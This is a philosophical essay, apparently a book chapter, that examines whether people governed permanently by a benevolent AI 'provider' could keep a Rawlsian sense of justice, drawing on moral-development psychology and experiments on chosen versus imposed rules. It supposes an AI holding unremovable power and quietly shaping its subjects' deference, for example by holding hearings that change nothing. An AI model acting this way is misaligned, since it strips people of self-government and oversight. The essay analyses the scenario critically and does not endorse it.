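No one has time to develop every ability, so people need others to do what they might have done themselves. Rawls pictures an orchestra whose members could each have learned any of the instruments. Each learns one, and by playing together they realise the abilities they all had. He calls such a group a social union, meaning that its members share a final end and value what they do together for its own sake. Even opponents in a game share an end, because both want a good game, which requires them to play fairly.

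Rawls calls a well-ordered society "a social union of social unions". Its members belong to many groups and also share the aim of making just institutions work. He thinks this is the richest common activity, and that people can fully share in it only if they accept the principles behind it. If he is right, they have a strong reason to keep their sense of justice.

He contrasts this with a "private society", whose members have separate ends and see institutions only as a means to them. They use public goods as drivers use a highway, each with their own destination. Their shares may happen to be perfectly fair, but nobody is moved by a desire to be just, so keeping the shares fair normally takes sanctions. A nation under a benevolent provider could easily become a private society, even with very good public services.

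Choirs, laboratories, chess clubs and congregations could largely make up for this. Rawls declines to rank social unions by their worth, and the Aristotelian Principle doesn't favour any particular activity. He remarks that a prisoner in a cell might invent elaborate ways of doing daily chores that other people hurry through. Subjects who couldn't govern could put the same energy into counterpoint or beekeeping, and would have more time for both. AI might be better at these things, but people kept playing chess after computers beat the world champion.

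A provider could still do harm by being too helpful. Rawls thinks that where institutions leave little room for demanding activities, people find life dull and lose their zest.

Clubs and choirs also give people only part of the reason they need to keep a sense of justice. Anyone who loves chess has a reason to play fair, because cheating spoils the game, but that doesn't give them a reason to care whether strangers in another province get their share of a housing fund. Private and associational life can therefore supply most of the enjoyment Rawls describes, but it mainly supports the morality of association.

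### Acting as a free and equal person

Rawls's last reason, which he takes from Kant, is that people want to express their nature as free and equal rational beings. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties choose principles only as free and equal beings. People who act from those principles express that nature, so Rawls concludes that the desire to be just and the desire to express one's nature are, for practical purposes, the same.

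This would also explain why justice has to come first. A person can be moderately fond of both music and travel, but someone who is just only until it requires too much sacrifice is letting circumstances determine how they live, and so isn't expressing their freedom.

Subordination doesn't prevent people from acting on principle. Frederick Douglass acted on his sense of duty to his friends while the law treated him as property. If he could express his nature as a free and equal being in this way, surely the comfortable subjects of a benevolent provider can too. Doing so might even matter more to them than to citizens of a democracy, because the institutions they live under don't confirm that they are anyone's political equals.

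But Rawls says that people realise this nature most fully when everyone tries to live by the principles and succeeds. The provider's subjects can treat one another as equals, but they can't make their shared institutions just. Those who put justice first are building their lives around an aim knowing that they will fail at a central part of it.

So this reason can still apply under permanent subordination, but in a bleaker form. In a just society, being just helps people to flourish. Under the provider, those who care about autonomy might keep their sense of justice mainly because they would think less of themselves without it. Those who care little about autonomy would hardly be moved by this reason.

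The partial sense of justice, which includes no objection to a ruler nobody can remove, would suit most subjects better than the full one. People who have it keep their friends and enjoy their clubs, and they have nothing to pretend about or mourn. By Rawls's thin theory of the good, many subjects with a full sense of justice would be better off exchanging it for the partial kind. A kindly provider might sincerely advise them to do so.

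A follower of Rawls could answer that this counts against the regime. Rawls claims only that justice and a person's good fit together in a just society. If people have to care less about justice to be happy, something is wrong with their society. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't give the subjects any reason to reject the advice.

### How much depends on autonomy

Scholars disagree about which of the four reasons is most important. Samuel Freeman, a student of Rawls who edited his collected papers, thinks it is the Kantian one, because a simpler argument leaves two gaps. That argument is that people enjoy using complex abilities (the Aristotelian Principle) and a sense of justice is a complex ability, so they have reason to develop it. But they could develop a different ability instead, such as mathematics, and enjoying being just wouldn't give them a reason to put justice above everything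 else. The desire to express one's nature as a free and equal being, which is the Kantian reason, fills both gaps because people can satisfy it only by acting justly and putting justice first.

Weithman reads Rawls as weighing reasons against one another. A person gives justice exactly as much weight as the other things it brings them: openness with others, protection for those they love, a share in the life of society, and the expression of their nature. In Weithman's reconstruction, the main argument is the comparison with love. That argument does not rule out being just most of the time and cheating now and then, and the Kantian argument is meant to rule that out. If the arguments succeed, keeping a sense of justice is each person's best reply to others who keep theirs, as honesty was for the households that felt guilt.

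If Freeman is right, subjects who care little about autonomy don't have enough reason to keep a sense of justice. If Weithman is right, love and shared activities can give them most of the reason they need, but not a reason never to make an exception. Close monitoring would leave few occasions for exceptions, so the subjects and everyone else might not notice that this reason is missing.

### Why Rawls changed his argument

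By the time he published *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had decided that his earlier account of stability was "not consistent with the view as a whole". Under free institutions, reasonable people come to hold different religious and philosophical views and go on disagreeing. A devout believer may think the best life lies in obeying God and attach no special value to autonomy, yet still be an excellent citizen. An argument that works only for people who share Kant's ideal won't win everyone's support in a free society.

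Weithman thinks disagreement also damages the argument from the shared life of society. People may find some of their neighbours' freely chosen activities trivial or even blasphemous, and take no pleasure in seeing them flourish.

Chow traces the problem to Rawls's idea of rationality. If a person's good is whatever they would most want after careful thought, Rawls can't also insist that everyone must want to realise a Kantian nature. Rawls had conceded that some people might not benefit from being just, and said that "their nature is their misfortune". They would have to obey just laws anyway, under threat of penalties if necessary. Chow finds this inconsistent with Rawls's view that nobody deserves their natural endowments, and suggests that such people might be owed compensation instead. But the penalties needn't express blame, since they protect everyone else, and Rawls argues that people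 in the original position would agree to them.

Rawls proposed an overlapping consensus in place of a single argument for everyone. Citizens share a political conception of justice, and each finds reasons to support it within their own religion or philosophy. One might support it because they believe God created people equal, and another because they value autonomy as Kant did. Rawls still described citizens as free and equal, but he drew this idea from democratic politics, so that people can accept it without agreeing about human nature. Citizens also need to know that others support the conception. They can learn this through what Rawls calls public reason, the practice of defending laws to one another with reasons that people of other faiths could accept.

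The change gives some subjects a firmer reason to be just. Someone whose religion teaches that cheating a stranger is a sin has a reason to stay honest that doesn't depend on who governs.

But people could also converge on supporting the provider. Utilitarians might support it because of the welfare it produces, and some religious believers because they think God gives rulers their authority. They would all be sincere, and the society might be very calm, but this would still not be the consensus Rawls had in mind, because they would be agreeing to a ruler rather than to terms of cooperation among equal citizens. They would also have less chance to learn about one another's motives through public reason, since their arguments about law would seldom decide anything.

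### Whether a mixture of motives is enough

Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, objects that Weithman offers a false choice between a society that depends on its members' sense of justice and one that depends on force. Real democracies combine willing cooperation with coercion, and most have been remarkably stable since the Second World War. Klosko cites estimates that voluntary tax compliance was 83.1% in the United States in 2006, about 78% in Britain in 2003 and about 62% in Italy in 2002. Klosko also complains that Rawls gives no empirical evidence for the Aristotelian Principle, and argues that people who never reach the morality of principles can still be good citizens.

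If democracies can function on a mixture of fairness, habit and fear of punishment, perhaps it doesn't matter much whether each of the provider's subjects benefits from being just.

Weithman answered in *Reply to Professor Klosko* (2015). In his rejoinder, *Stability* (2015), Klosko quotes Weithman's central point that Rawls cared about the stability of conceptions of justice, not of regimes. Klosko responds that Rawls cared about both, because Rawls expected a conception of justice that people willingly support to keep their society stable as well.

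Klosko seems right about Rawls and about the fact that a regime can survive on mixed motives. But a provider with decisive AI can keep its regime going whatever its subjects' motives are, so its survival isn't evidence either way about whether they have good reason to be just. We can't infer people's motives from tax figures either, because someone may pay on time out of fairness or out of concern about an audit.

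Democracies also differ from the provider's regime in who controls coercion. Voters who pay their taxes partly out of fear can still change the tax and dismiss the government that collects it, whereas the provider's subjects would depend on enforcement they could neither change nor replace. Wherever that enforcement didn't reach, they would find out how many of their neighbours had been honest only because of it.

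## Evidence from children's moral development

The worry that a provider's subjects would remain like children assumes that children take their morality from the people in charge of them. Psychologists have studied this assumption for about a century, and it is only partly true. Small children defer to adults about many things, but by the age of three or four most won't accept that a teacher could make hitting all right.

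### Piaget's two moralities

Jean Piaget, from whom Rawls took the contrast between the morality of authority and the later moralities, asked Swiss boys to teach him to play marbles, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys tended to think that the rules came from adults and had to stay as they were. MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education* quotes a ten-year-old, Ben, who still objected to another child's new rule because "it's outside of the rules". Older boys thought the players could change a rule if they all agreed.

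Piaget also told children pairs of stories. In one pair, a boy breaks fifteen cups by accident and another breaks one cup while sneaking some jam. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage. Piaget thought that small children see a rule as a fact about the world, like the fact that the sun shines by day. They judge people by whether they broke the rule and give little weight to their intentions.

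In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget explains these results by two kinds of respect. A child's respect for adults is one-sided and gives the child a real sense of duty, but the duty is to obey. Respect among equals is mutual, and children who play, quarrel and make up with one another gradually come to want to treat others as they would like to be treated, without outside pressure. Piaget calls this autonomy. Between obedience and autonomy, children often think lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it, but they still take the rule from outside themselves.

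Up to the age of seven or eight, children think that whatever an adult commands is just, although they already object when adults break their own rules, for instance by punishing someone who did nothing. From about eight to eleven, they put equality above authority. From eleven or twelve, they also consider people's circumstances, and may think it fair to make things easier for younger players in a game.

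Piaget concludes that adult authority can't produce a sense of justice by itself. He thinks that even authority used justly has the effect of "weakening what constitutes the essence of justice", because justice depends on equality and free consent, and a child who submits has neither. If he is right, a provider couldn't give people a sense of justice by ruling well. But he allows that adults have enormous influence when they practise give and take with children and teach by example. A provider could do this in many everyday matters, but not on the question of who rules.

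His evidence for the cause is weaker than his evidence for the ages. Children's games become more organised at about the same time as their sense of equality grows, which is what one would expect if cooperation teaches justice, but both changes might simply come from getting cleverer. He also admits that no experiment could show whether a conscience can form without early respect for adults. Some of his remarks about parents rest on little more than watching families on Sunday evening trains. (He thought the average parent resembled an unintelligent government that keeps adding laws, however contradictory.)

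A narrower version of his claim has better support. *Origins and Development of Morality* (Killen and Smetana, 2015) reviews studies of how young children settle disputes over toys. Children left alone argue about fairness, bargain and trade, while supervised children are more likely to ask a teacher to settle the dispute. These studies record what children do at the time and don't show that supervised children lose the ability to negotiate. But an AI ruler that could settle any quarrel between neighbours within a minute would give adults the same alternative to negotiating throughout their lives.

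### Kohlberg's stages and where Rawls's fit

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into adulthood. He gave people moral dilemmas, the best known of which concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. Should he steal it? Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons rather than their answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages:

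1. An act is wrong if people get punished for it.
2. People should follow rules when it serves their interests, and should return favours.
3. People should live up to what those close to them expect.
4. People should obey the law and do their duty, because society depends on it.
5. Laws should protect rights and rest on terms that people could agree to.
6. People should act on universal principles of justice, even against the law.

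Rawls notes that his morality of association parallels Kohlberg's stages three to five. His morality of authority doesn't match stage one very well, because children at stage one obey to avoid punishment rather than out of love.

People at stage four would be easy for a provider to govern, because they would keep the law conscientiously, worry about disorder, and see little reason to ask who had given the lawmaker its position. They are also common in democracies. Kohlberg and his colleagues followed 58 American boys for twenty years, and few of them got beyond stage four as adults. The interviews may have underrated people who act on principles they can't put into words. Even so, if most people under a provider stopped at stage four, that alone wouldn't show that the provider had stunted their moral development.

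### What children won't let a teacher permit

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted that young children see all rules the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the interview that he and his colleagues developed. The interviewer tells a child about someone pushing another child off a swing, or coming to school in pyjamas, and asks whether it was wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at another school, and finally why.

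By their fourth birthday, most children judge pushing someone differently from wearing pyjamas to school. They think pushing is wrong at any school, whatever the head teacher says, because it hurts someone. They think wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule forbids it, and that the head teacher could change the rule.

Nucci and Turiel (1978) tested these categories against real events in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*. They observed ten preschools and then interviewed children who had seen the same incidents as the observer. The children agreed with the researchers on whether an incident was moral or conventional in 83% of cases. Much later, Smetana, Rote and colleagues interviewed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year for *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children’s moral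 judgments*. At the first interview, the children already distinguished moral from conventional acts on almost every measure. Their sense that moral wrongs don't depend on authority grew during the year.

An experiment that Killen and Smetana describe tested whether children had simply memorised which acts make adults angriest. Three-year-olds heard about acts with nonsense names, so they couldn't have learned the answers in advance. When the interviewer said that an act was wrong everywhere and affected other people's welfare, the children judged it as they judged hitting. When the interviewer said that adults in one place had forbidden an act that harmed nobody, the children judged it as they judged wearing pyjamas.

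Other researchers have found the same pattern among four- and six-year-olds from poorer families in Hong Kong and among children in Cartagena, Colombia. In Italy, Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*, told 87 children and adolescents that an authority had allowed various breaches of rules. Participants of every age were less willing to accept the moral breaches than the others. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports more than 100 supporting studies. Across studies, the difference is usually moderate and increases with age.

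These results are a serious problem for Piaget's account of small children and for one of Rawls's claims. Rawls thought a young child lacks the idea of justification, but a three-year-old who says that hitting is wrong "because it hurts" has at least the beginnings of that idea. The results are less of a problem for the rest of Rawls's account, which is about what moves people to act. Piaget noticed that six- and seven-year-olds called it naughty to hit back but did it all the time. A child can know that a teacher couldn't make hitting right and still lack a normally effective desire to be just.

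Small children are also quite deferential about other rules. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson told 129 children aged four to nine stories about rules that adults or children had invented. The children thought that conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children, and they judged a child who broke or changed a rule more strictly than an adult who did. In *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior in Relation to Type of Aggression*, a Californian study of children aged six, eight and ten, the younger children appealed to authority more often and the older ones to personal choice.

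### Fair shares, and harms that adults excuse

Most of the classic interviews were about hitting and stealing, but Rawls's principles are largely about how institutions distribute things. Young children are much less sure about distribution. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos of harm, broken conventions and unfair sharing, such as one child taking more chalk than another. The four-year-olds judged harm to be the worst and unfair sharing to be about as bad as breaking a convention, even when the two children in the video had worked equally hard to bring the chalk outside.

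Yucel and colleagues also asked 30 of the children whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if the teacher allowed them. The children still said "not okay" 70% of the time for harm, 68% for unfair sharing and 64% for broken conventions, differences small enough to be due to chance. This result doesn't reproduce Turiel's distinction, but it hardly shows blind obedience either, since the children usually rejected the teacher's permission even for broken conventions such as wearing pyjamas. They may have been loyal to the rules themselves, or to parents who taught them the rules. Thirty children are also too few to outweigh decades of other interviews.

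In earlier work that Yucel and colleagues cite, six- and eight-year-olds took unfair sharing more seriously than broken conventions but less seriously than hitting. Both children and adults also judged unfairness more harshly when the researchers pointed out the harm it did. This matters for the provider's subjects because nobody in their society goes hungry or gets hurt for lack of a vote. If people need to see a victim before they treat unfairness as a moral matter, political inequality under a kind ruler would be unusually easy to overlook.

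Adults don't always resist authority as firmly as the interviews with children might suggest. Kelly and colleagues, in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), and a later team tested more serious cases, including whipping, slavery and wife-beating. Their participants often departed from the moral pattern, with some letting an authority, or the customs of another time or place, affect whether they judged an act wrong. Other researchers dispute the methods of both studies. If the findings hold, people may find it easier to reject a teacher's permission for a playground push than to condemn a cruelty that an established institution permits.

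In most of the cultural exceptions, people treat more kinds of rule, not fewer, as beyond anyone's power to change. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, who thought it seriously wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that the interviewees did see a victim, since they believed the father's soul would lose its salvation. But in two recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, people called some taboo acts harmless and still gave the moral pattern of answers. Orthodox Jewish children in another study thought no authority could lift certain religious rules, though they didn't apply those rules to everyone else.

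A provider might meet its strongest resistance in religious communities if it tried to change something they regard as God's law. The same habit of mind could also help the provider if its subjects came to see its rule as part of the natural order.

### Warmth, reasons and a vote at school

Rawls adapted his conditions for good parenting from reviews by the psychologists Eleanor Maccoby and Martin Hoffman. Hoffman distinguished parents who explain how an act hurt someone from those who rely on threats and force and those who withdraw affection. Children whose parents mostly explain tend to show more concern for others and more guilt about harming them. The links are usually modest, and they don't show that explaining is the cause, because a calm and considerate child is also easier to reason with.

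Much of this research measures whether children comply, so it is limited evidence that people could develop a sense of justice under a provider that is patient and explains everything. Killen and Smetana describe research on conscience as testing whether children willingly follow their parents' norms and resist temptation. In a typical experiment, an adult tells a child not to touch an attractive toy and leaves the room. A child who leaves the toy alone has accepted the rule, but might have done so out of love for the adult or because the toy belongs to someone else. Warm, well-explained authority could therefore produce very good behaviour without moving people beyond a morality of authority.

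Kohlberg later tried giving young people a share in making the rules. From 1974 he advised the Cluster School, a small alternative programme inside a public high school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Students and teachers each had one vote at its weekly meeting. He called this kind of school a "just community". When somebody stole money from a purse and nobody owned up, the members came to see the theft as the whole group's problem and eventually agreed that everyone would chip in to pay the money back.

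This evidence is suggestive but thin. The students had chosen an unusual school, the teachers were enthusiasts, and the meetings also gave everyone a lot of practice in moral argument, so we can't tell how much the votes contributed. The school is still a useful comparison because the city's education authorities could have overruled or closed it, and the students couldn't have voted those authorities out. This was close to local self-government under a final veto, the most generous arrangement that benevolent AI rule allows. If the votes did help, they helped even though the students weren't sovereign. But the students knew that they would leave school in a few years and become full citizens.

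### What a "childlike" population would be like

If subjects related to the provider as real children relate to adults, they wouldn't do whatever it told them. If it announced that people could beat their neighbours, nearly everyone would think the beatings wrong and the announcement outrageous. They would be honest with friends, ashamed of cruelty, and able to criticise the provider if it broke its own rules, as children under eight already criticise adults for doing the same.

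People under benevolent AI rule would defer to it on the kinds of matters that children leave to authority. Four-year-olds let a head teacher decide about clothes and forms of address, because those rules help people fit in with one another and could easily have been different. Much of government involves similar choices, such as the route of a railway or the day for collecting rubbish, and subjects could reasonably leave these to an AI that chooses well. They might then come to see the question of who governs in the same way, as one more arrangement that works. Rawls would class that question with rights, which no authority may set aside, but it lacks the visible signs of harm, such as tears or a torn picture, that help small children recognise a moral wrong quickly.

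So people under benevolent AI rule are more likely to be competent in personal morality and deferential on public questions than to be generally childish. This is close to the partial sense of justice that Rawls's third law suggested for thoughtful subjects, though here people might reach it without much thought. The prediction of personal competence has strong support, but the prediction of deference extrapolates a long way from children's judgments about matters such as pyjamas and chalk. Adults who have read some history may classify political power quite differently from the way preschoolers classify school rules.

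The comparison with childhood also has limits that favour the subjects. Much of a small child's deference comes from not yet understanding other people's intentions or the reasons for rules, and adults do understand these things. Good parents mean to let go, and Piaget thought that children approaching adolescence begin, secretly at least, to consider themselves the adults' equals. By the time people think seriously about the provider, they have already been through this with their parents and have argued with friends and siblings for years. They don't learn morality over again from their government. (How adults react when someone imposes a rule on them is a separate question, which experiments can address more directly.)

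Piaget recognised exceptions, people in whom one-sided respect never turns into mutual respect. Some stay in permanent revolt, while others submit inwardly for good and become what he calls "adults who remain children all their lives". But he was describing relations between children and the adults who raise them. His account gives no reason to think a distant ruler could have the same effect on people whose parents had let them grow up.

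Later generations might be at greater risk of not developing a sense of justice. Piaget expected children to develop faster morally where the adults around them treat one another as equals, as he thought adults in modern societies did. The first children born under AI rule would have parents who remembered voting, serving on juries and losing arguments that mattered. Those children's grandchildren would grow up among adults who had always been able to ask the AI to settle their disagreements.

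## Experiments on imposed rules, chosen rules and machine authority

A provider's subjects would have no part in choosing their rules, however good the rules were. Economists have tested whether choosing a rule matters by imposing it on some groups and letting others vote for it. People often cooperate more under a rule they chose, but this effect is less reliable than the best-known result suggests.

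Cooperation isn't the same as a sense of justice, and few of the experiments directly measure any of its four signs: the reasons people give for feeling guilty, their concern for strangers, their support for reform, and how they act when approval and punishment stop.

### A vote that a computer may ignore

A simple comparison between groups that voted for a rule and groups that had it imposed on them would be misleading, because groups that vote for a cooperative rule probably contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved better anyway. To avoid this problem, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had everybody vote and then had a computer ignore some groups' votes at random and decide for them.

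Their participants were 276 undergraduates at Brown University in the United States, who played anonymously in groups of four. They played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the choice facing the two households that share timber. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if neither did, each got 40. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 60. By the tenth round, only 7% of participants were cooperating.

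The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner, which would cut the cheat's points from 60 to 48. They learned whether the computer had counted their group's votes and whether the fine now applied. The table shows how many students in groups with the fine cooperated in the next round.

| | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
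| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row overstates the effect of choosing, because the groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. Among supporters alone, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when their group had chosen the fine. Opponents behaved the same in that round regardless of who had decided.

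Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute roughly 4 of these points to the kind of people in each group, 36 to the fine and 14 to having chosen it.

A successful vote also tells people that others in their group wanted the fine, which might make them more trusting. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students. The computer imposed the fine on most groups but told some of them that at least two members had voted for it. In those groups, 63% of those who supported the fine cooperated, well below 82%. So most of the effect doesn't seem to come from learning how others voted.

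The result is less solid than it looks in the table. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared only groups whose votes had split two against two, the gap over the next ten rounds was 8 points and could easily have been due to chance, though there were only 11 such groups. Choosing made almost no difference among supporters with high maths scores (77% against 76%), but it made a difference of 49 points among those with lower scores. These subgroups are also small, but an effect this uneven may not reflect how people in general respond to self-government.

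The students who cooperated may have been giving up points. Even with the fine, cooperating earns more than cheating only if the partner is at least 94% likely to cooperate. At the actual rate of 72%, a cooperator in a group that chose the fine could expect 38.8 points, while a cheat could expect 45.8. Perhaps these students cared about treating an anonymous partner fairly, which would be some evidence of concern for strangers, or perhaps they were just too optimistic about their partners. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and since the fine stayed in force, it doesn't show what people do when punishment stops.

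A benevolent provider could also cite these results in favor of imposing rules. The imposed fine raised cooperation from 15% to 50%. Groups that were free to choose often rejected it, as 47% of the students voted against it. Across all the groups whose votes decided the matter, including those that rejected the fine, 43% of students cooperated in the next round. A ruler who always imposed the fine would have done at least as well. In *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier (2020) found the same difficulty across many experiments. Cooperation tends to be higher under rules people choose, but many people fail to adopt such rules and then often do badly. Dannenberg and Gallier therefore do not conclude that choice is better than outside enforcement.

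### Elected monitors and leaders drawn by lot

A provider both makes the rules and enforces them. Some experimenters have come closer to this arrangement by varying how one person gets power over the others. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews several such experiments, including one that Baldassarri and Grossman ran in Uganda.

The participants were 1,543 members of 50 farmers' associations, playing in groups of about ten. In each round, a farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and privately decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally. After two rounds, one farmer in some groups became a monitor, who could pay one coin to take three from anyone whose contribution seemed too low. Some of these groups chose their monitor by lot, and others elected one by secret ballot.

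Farmers gave 15% more under a monitor drawn by lot than with no monitor, and 25% more under an elected one. The elected monitors' advantage, about 9%, appeared in their first round in office, before they had punished anyone. Farmers punished by an elected monitor raised their next contribution by nearly a whole coin, compared with just over half a coin for those punished by a monitor drawn by lot.

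The farmers tended to elect men who were richer and better educated than average. Those traits made no difference to contributions when the lottery picked such people, which suggests that the election itself mattered. But the farmers may have seen qualities in their candidates that the researchers couldn't.

More than half of the improvement came from having a monitor at all, even an unelected one. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the rest to legitimacy, because people feel more obliged to obey someone they elected. This effect matters for governing, but it is evidence of deference to an authority rather than of any of the four signs of a sense of justice, since people can have a morality of authority towards a leader they elected.

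Schories adapted the Brown design for 280 participants in Hamburg. Each group of four had a leader who could introduce the fine. Half of the groups elected their leader, and the others drew one by lot. A computer again overrode some leaders at random. When an elected leader introduced the fine, cooperation in the next round was about 17 points higher than when the computer did, although the statistical evidence for this gap is fairly weak. With leaders drawn by lot, the difference was under one point. The elected leaders hadn't been especially cooperative themselves, so their example is unlikely to explain the gap.

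People were therefore no more willing to follow a good rule when an unelected leader introduced it than when a computer did, but the leader didn't provoke them into cheating either. This experiment is probably the closest of these to the provider's position, and it suggests that the provider's subjects would follow a reasonable rule about as well as its incentives lead them to, without the extra willingness that comes from having a say.

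### When choosing makes no difference

Markussen and Tyran list many experiments that found a benefit from choosing rules and 11 that found mixed or statistically insignificant effects. They conclude that the benefit hasn't been established as a regular effect, and they keep that conclusion in the published version of their review, *A Dividend of Democracy* (2025). They describe the studies one by one instead of pooling the results, so the review gives no average effect. Counting the studies on each side wouldn't give one either, since positive results may be easier to publish.

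In an experiment by Gallier, voting on a penalty for free riders made its supporters more cooperative and made opponents who lost the vote less cooperative by about as much. Nobody loses a vote under a provider, so this particular grievance would not arise.

Jensen and Markussen found a much stronger benefit in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. They think this is because members of a small group learn more from each vote about how the voter will behave. Nobody knows whether any benefit survives in an electorate of millions. This uncertainty is a reason to give subjects control over small local matters.

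Choosing may also matter mainly when people depend on one another. In *The democracy effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024) proposed a simpler way to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of who chooses, and it confirmed the result from Brown. But they found no effect of choosing in a new experiment in which people worked at a task and their earnings didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

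Frohlich and Oppenheimer had found the opposite in 1990, in an experiment in which participants shared what they earned from their work. Groups that discussed and voted on a principle for sharing the money worked harder than groups that received one from the experimenter. Theirs comes closest of these studies to Rawls's subject, because the participants were choosing a principle of distributive justice. But it measured effort rather than a sense of justice, and it combined voting with discussion, so we can't tell which mattered. If choosing matters most where people share the results of one another's work, people under AI rule would benefit less from a vote once machines did most of that work.

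The Ugandan result hasn't held up everywhere either. *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* cites two experiments from 2020 that found no significant differences in group behaviour, and calls the evidence on delegated enforcement inconclusive. In *Elections and collective action*, Baldwin and Mvukiyehe (2015) studied the introduction of elections for clan chiefs in Liberia. The elections didn't significantly improve most kinds of collective action. They reduced contributions to shared projects and increased participation in protests and riots.

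Economists would usually count this as a failure, but it is harder to judge from Rawls's point of view, because support for reform is one of the four signs and people who want reform often protest. To know whether these Liberians were showing a sense of justice, we would need to know what they were protesting about and on whose behalf.

### Being heard without having influence

Psychologists have studied the effect of letting people voice an opinion without giving them a vote. In the classic experiment, reported by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in 1990, students had to meet a goal that the experimenter set for a task. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some gave it only after hearing that the decision was final, and some had no chance to speak. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke after the decision rated it fairer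 than those who couldn't speak did.

One explanation is that listening to people shows them respect. The students in the too-late group knew they couldn't change the goal, so their reaction didn't depend on a false belief about their influence. If people feel that they count when they are heard, regular consultation might build real allegiance to shared institutions, as Rawls hoped in his imagined Kazanistan. A provider could offer this consultation openly, without any deception that its subjects might later discover.

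The less comfortable explanation is that speaking makes people feel fairly treated whether or not they are. A provider could then hold hearings, change nothing, and still have subjects who sincerely praised the process. Their contentment would make them less likely to ask why their opinions never decided anything. The experiment measures none of the four signs, and the students' ratings don't show which explanation is right, because someone who feels fairly treated may or may not become fairer to others.

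The Brown experiment suggests that stating a preference doesn't have the same effect as making the decision. Every student voted, but the votes of those whom the computer overrode had no influence on the result. Supporters of the fine in those groups got the rule they wanted and still cooperated much less than supporters whose votes had counted. But a computer that discards votes at random and without explanation is a poor model of respectful consultation. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a decision-maker that read and answered people's arguments.

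### Machines that share out money and manage people

A machine can design rules that people like. Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system at DeepMind, Google's AI company, to divide up money in an investment game. Players started with unequal wealth and paid into a common fund, and the AI had to return the proceeds in a way that most of them would vote for. Its scheme reduced the initial inequality, penalised people who contributed little, and won a majority vote against a scheme designed by humans.

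The players judged the scheme and had the final say. Their votes don't show that they would have accepted the same scheme from a ruler, or that they supported it for reasons of justice. A provider could use this method to predict which scheme would win and then impose it without a vote. Its subjects would get the distribution most of them preferred, but they would lose whatever cooperation comes from having chosen it.

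In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) put people under working AI managers in a factory built inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 players, mostly young men, each made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. A manager watched, rated each attempt and set the player's pay. The researchers randomly assigned each player to a human manager, a human manager advised by an AI, or one of two AI systems.

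The human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed fixed rules about players' progress paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair. They also showed no significant loss of motivation, though the data can't rule out a modest one. The other AI, which had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents. Its workers felt less fairly treated, and their motivation fell.

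Players under human managers felt wronged when their rating was lower than the one they had given themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the AI with fixed rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less intention, and so less disrespect, in a machine's decisions. They worry that companies could use this to exploit workers quietly.

A benevolent provider wouldn't do that on purpose, but it could still make mistakes. If Mara's counterparts in the other district lost 200 credits a year to a machine's error, they might take it less personally than if an official had cheated them, and complain less. The workers in Minecraft judged only their own treatment and couldn't talk to one another, so the experiment doesn't measure concern for strangers or support for reform. But it is relevant to resentment, which Rawls counts as a moral feeling.

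If people don't resent a machine's stinginess because they see no ill will behind it, they may not be grateful for its generosity either. Rawls thinks attachment depends on seeing good intentions, so if this is right, people would be less likely to form a childlike attachment to an AI provider than to a group of generous humans. The Minecraft factory experiment couldn't test this because nobody in it was generous enough.

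Being managed by a machine may also affect how people treat one another. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,153 people. The researchers describe the main experiment in *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), a Technical University of Munich article for managers. About 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. The researchers then asked them to advise other people writing slogans. Workers under the algorithm gave about 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality, although their slogans were just as good.

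This experiment comes closest of them all to measuring concern for strangers, because the workers were helping people they had no tie to. But advice is a favour that nobody has a right to, so someone unwilling to make the effort to share tips on slogans might still return money that belongs to someone else.

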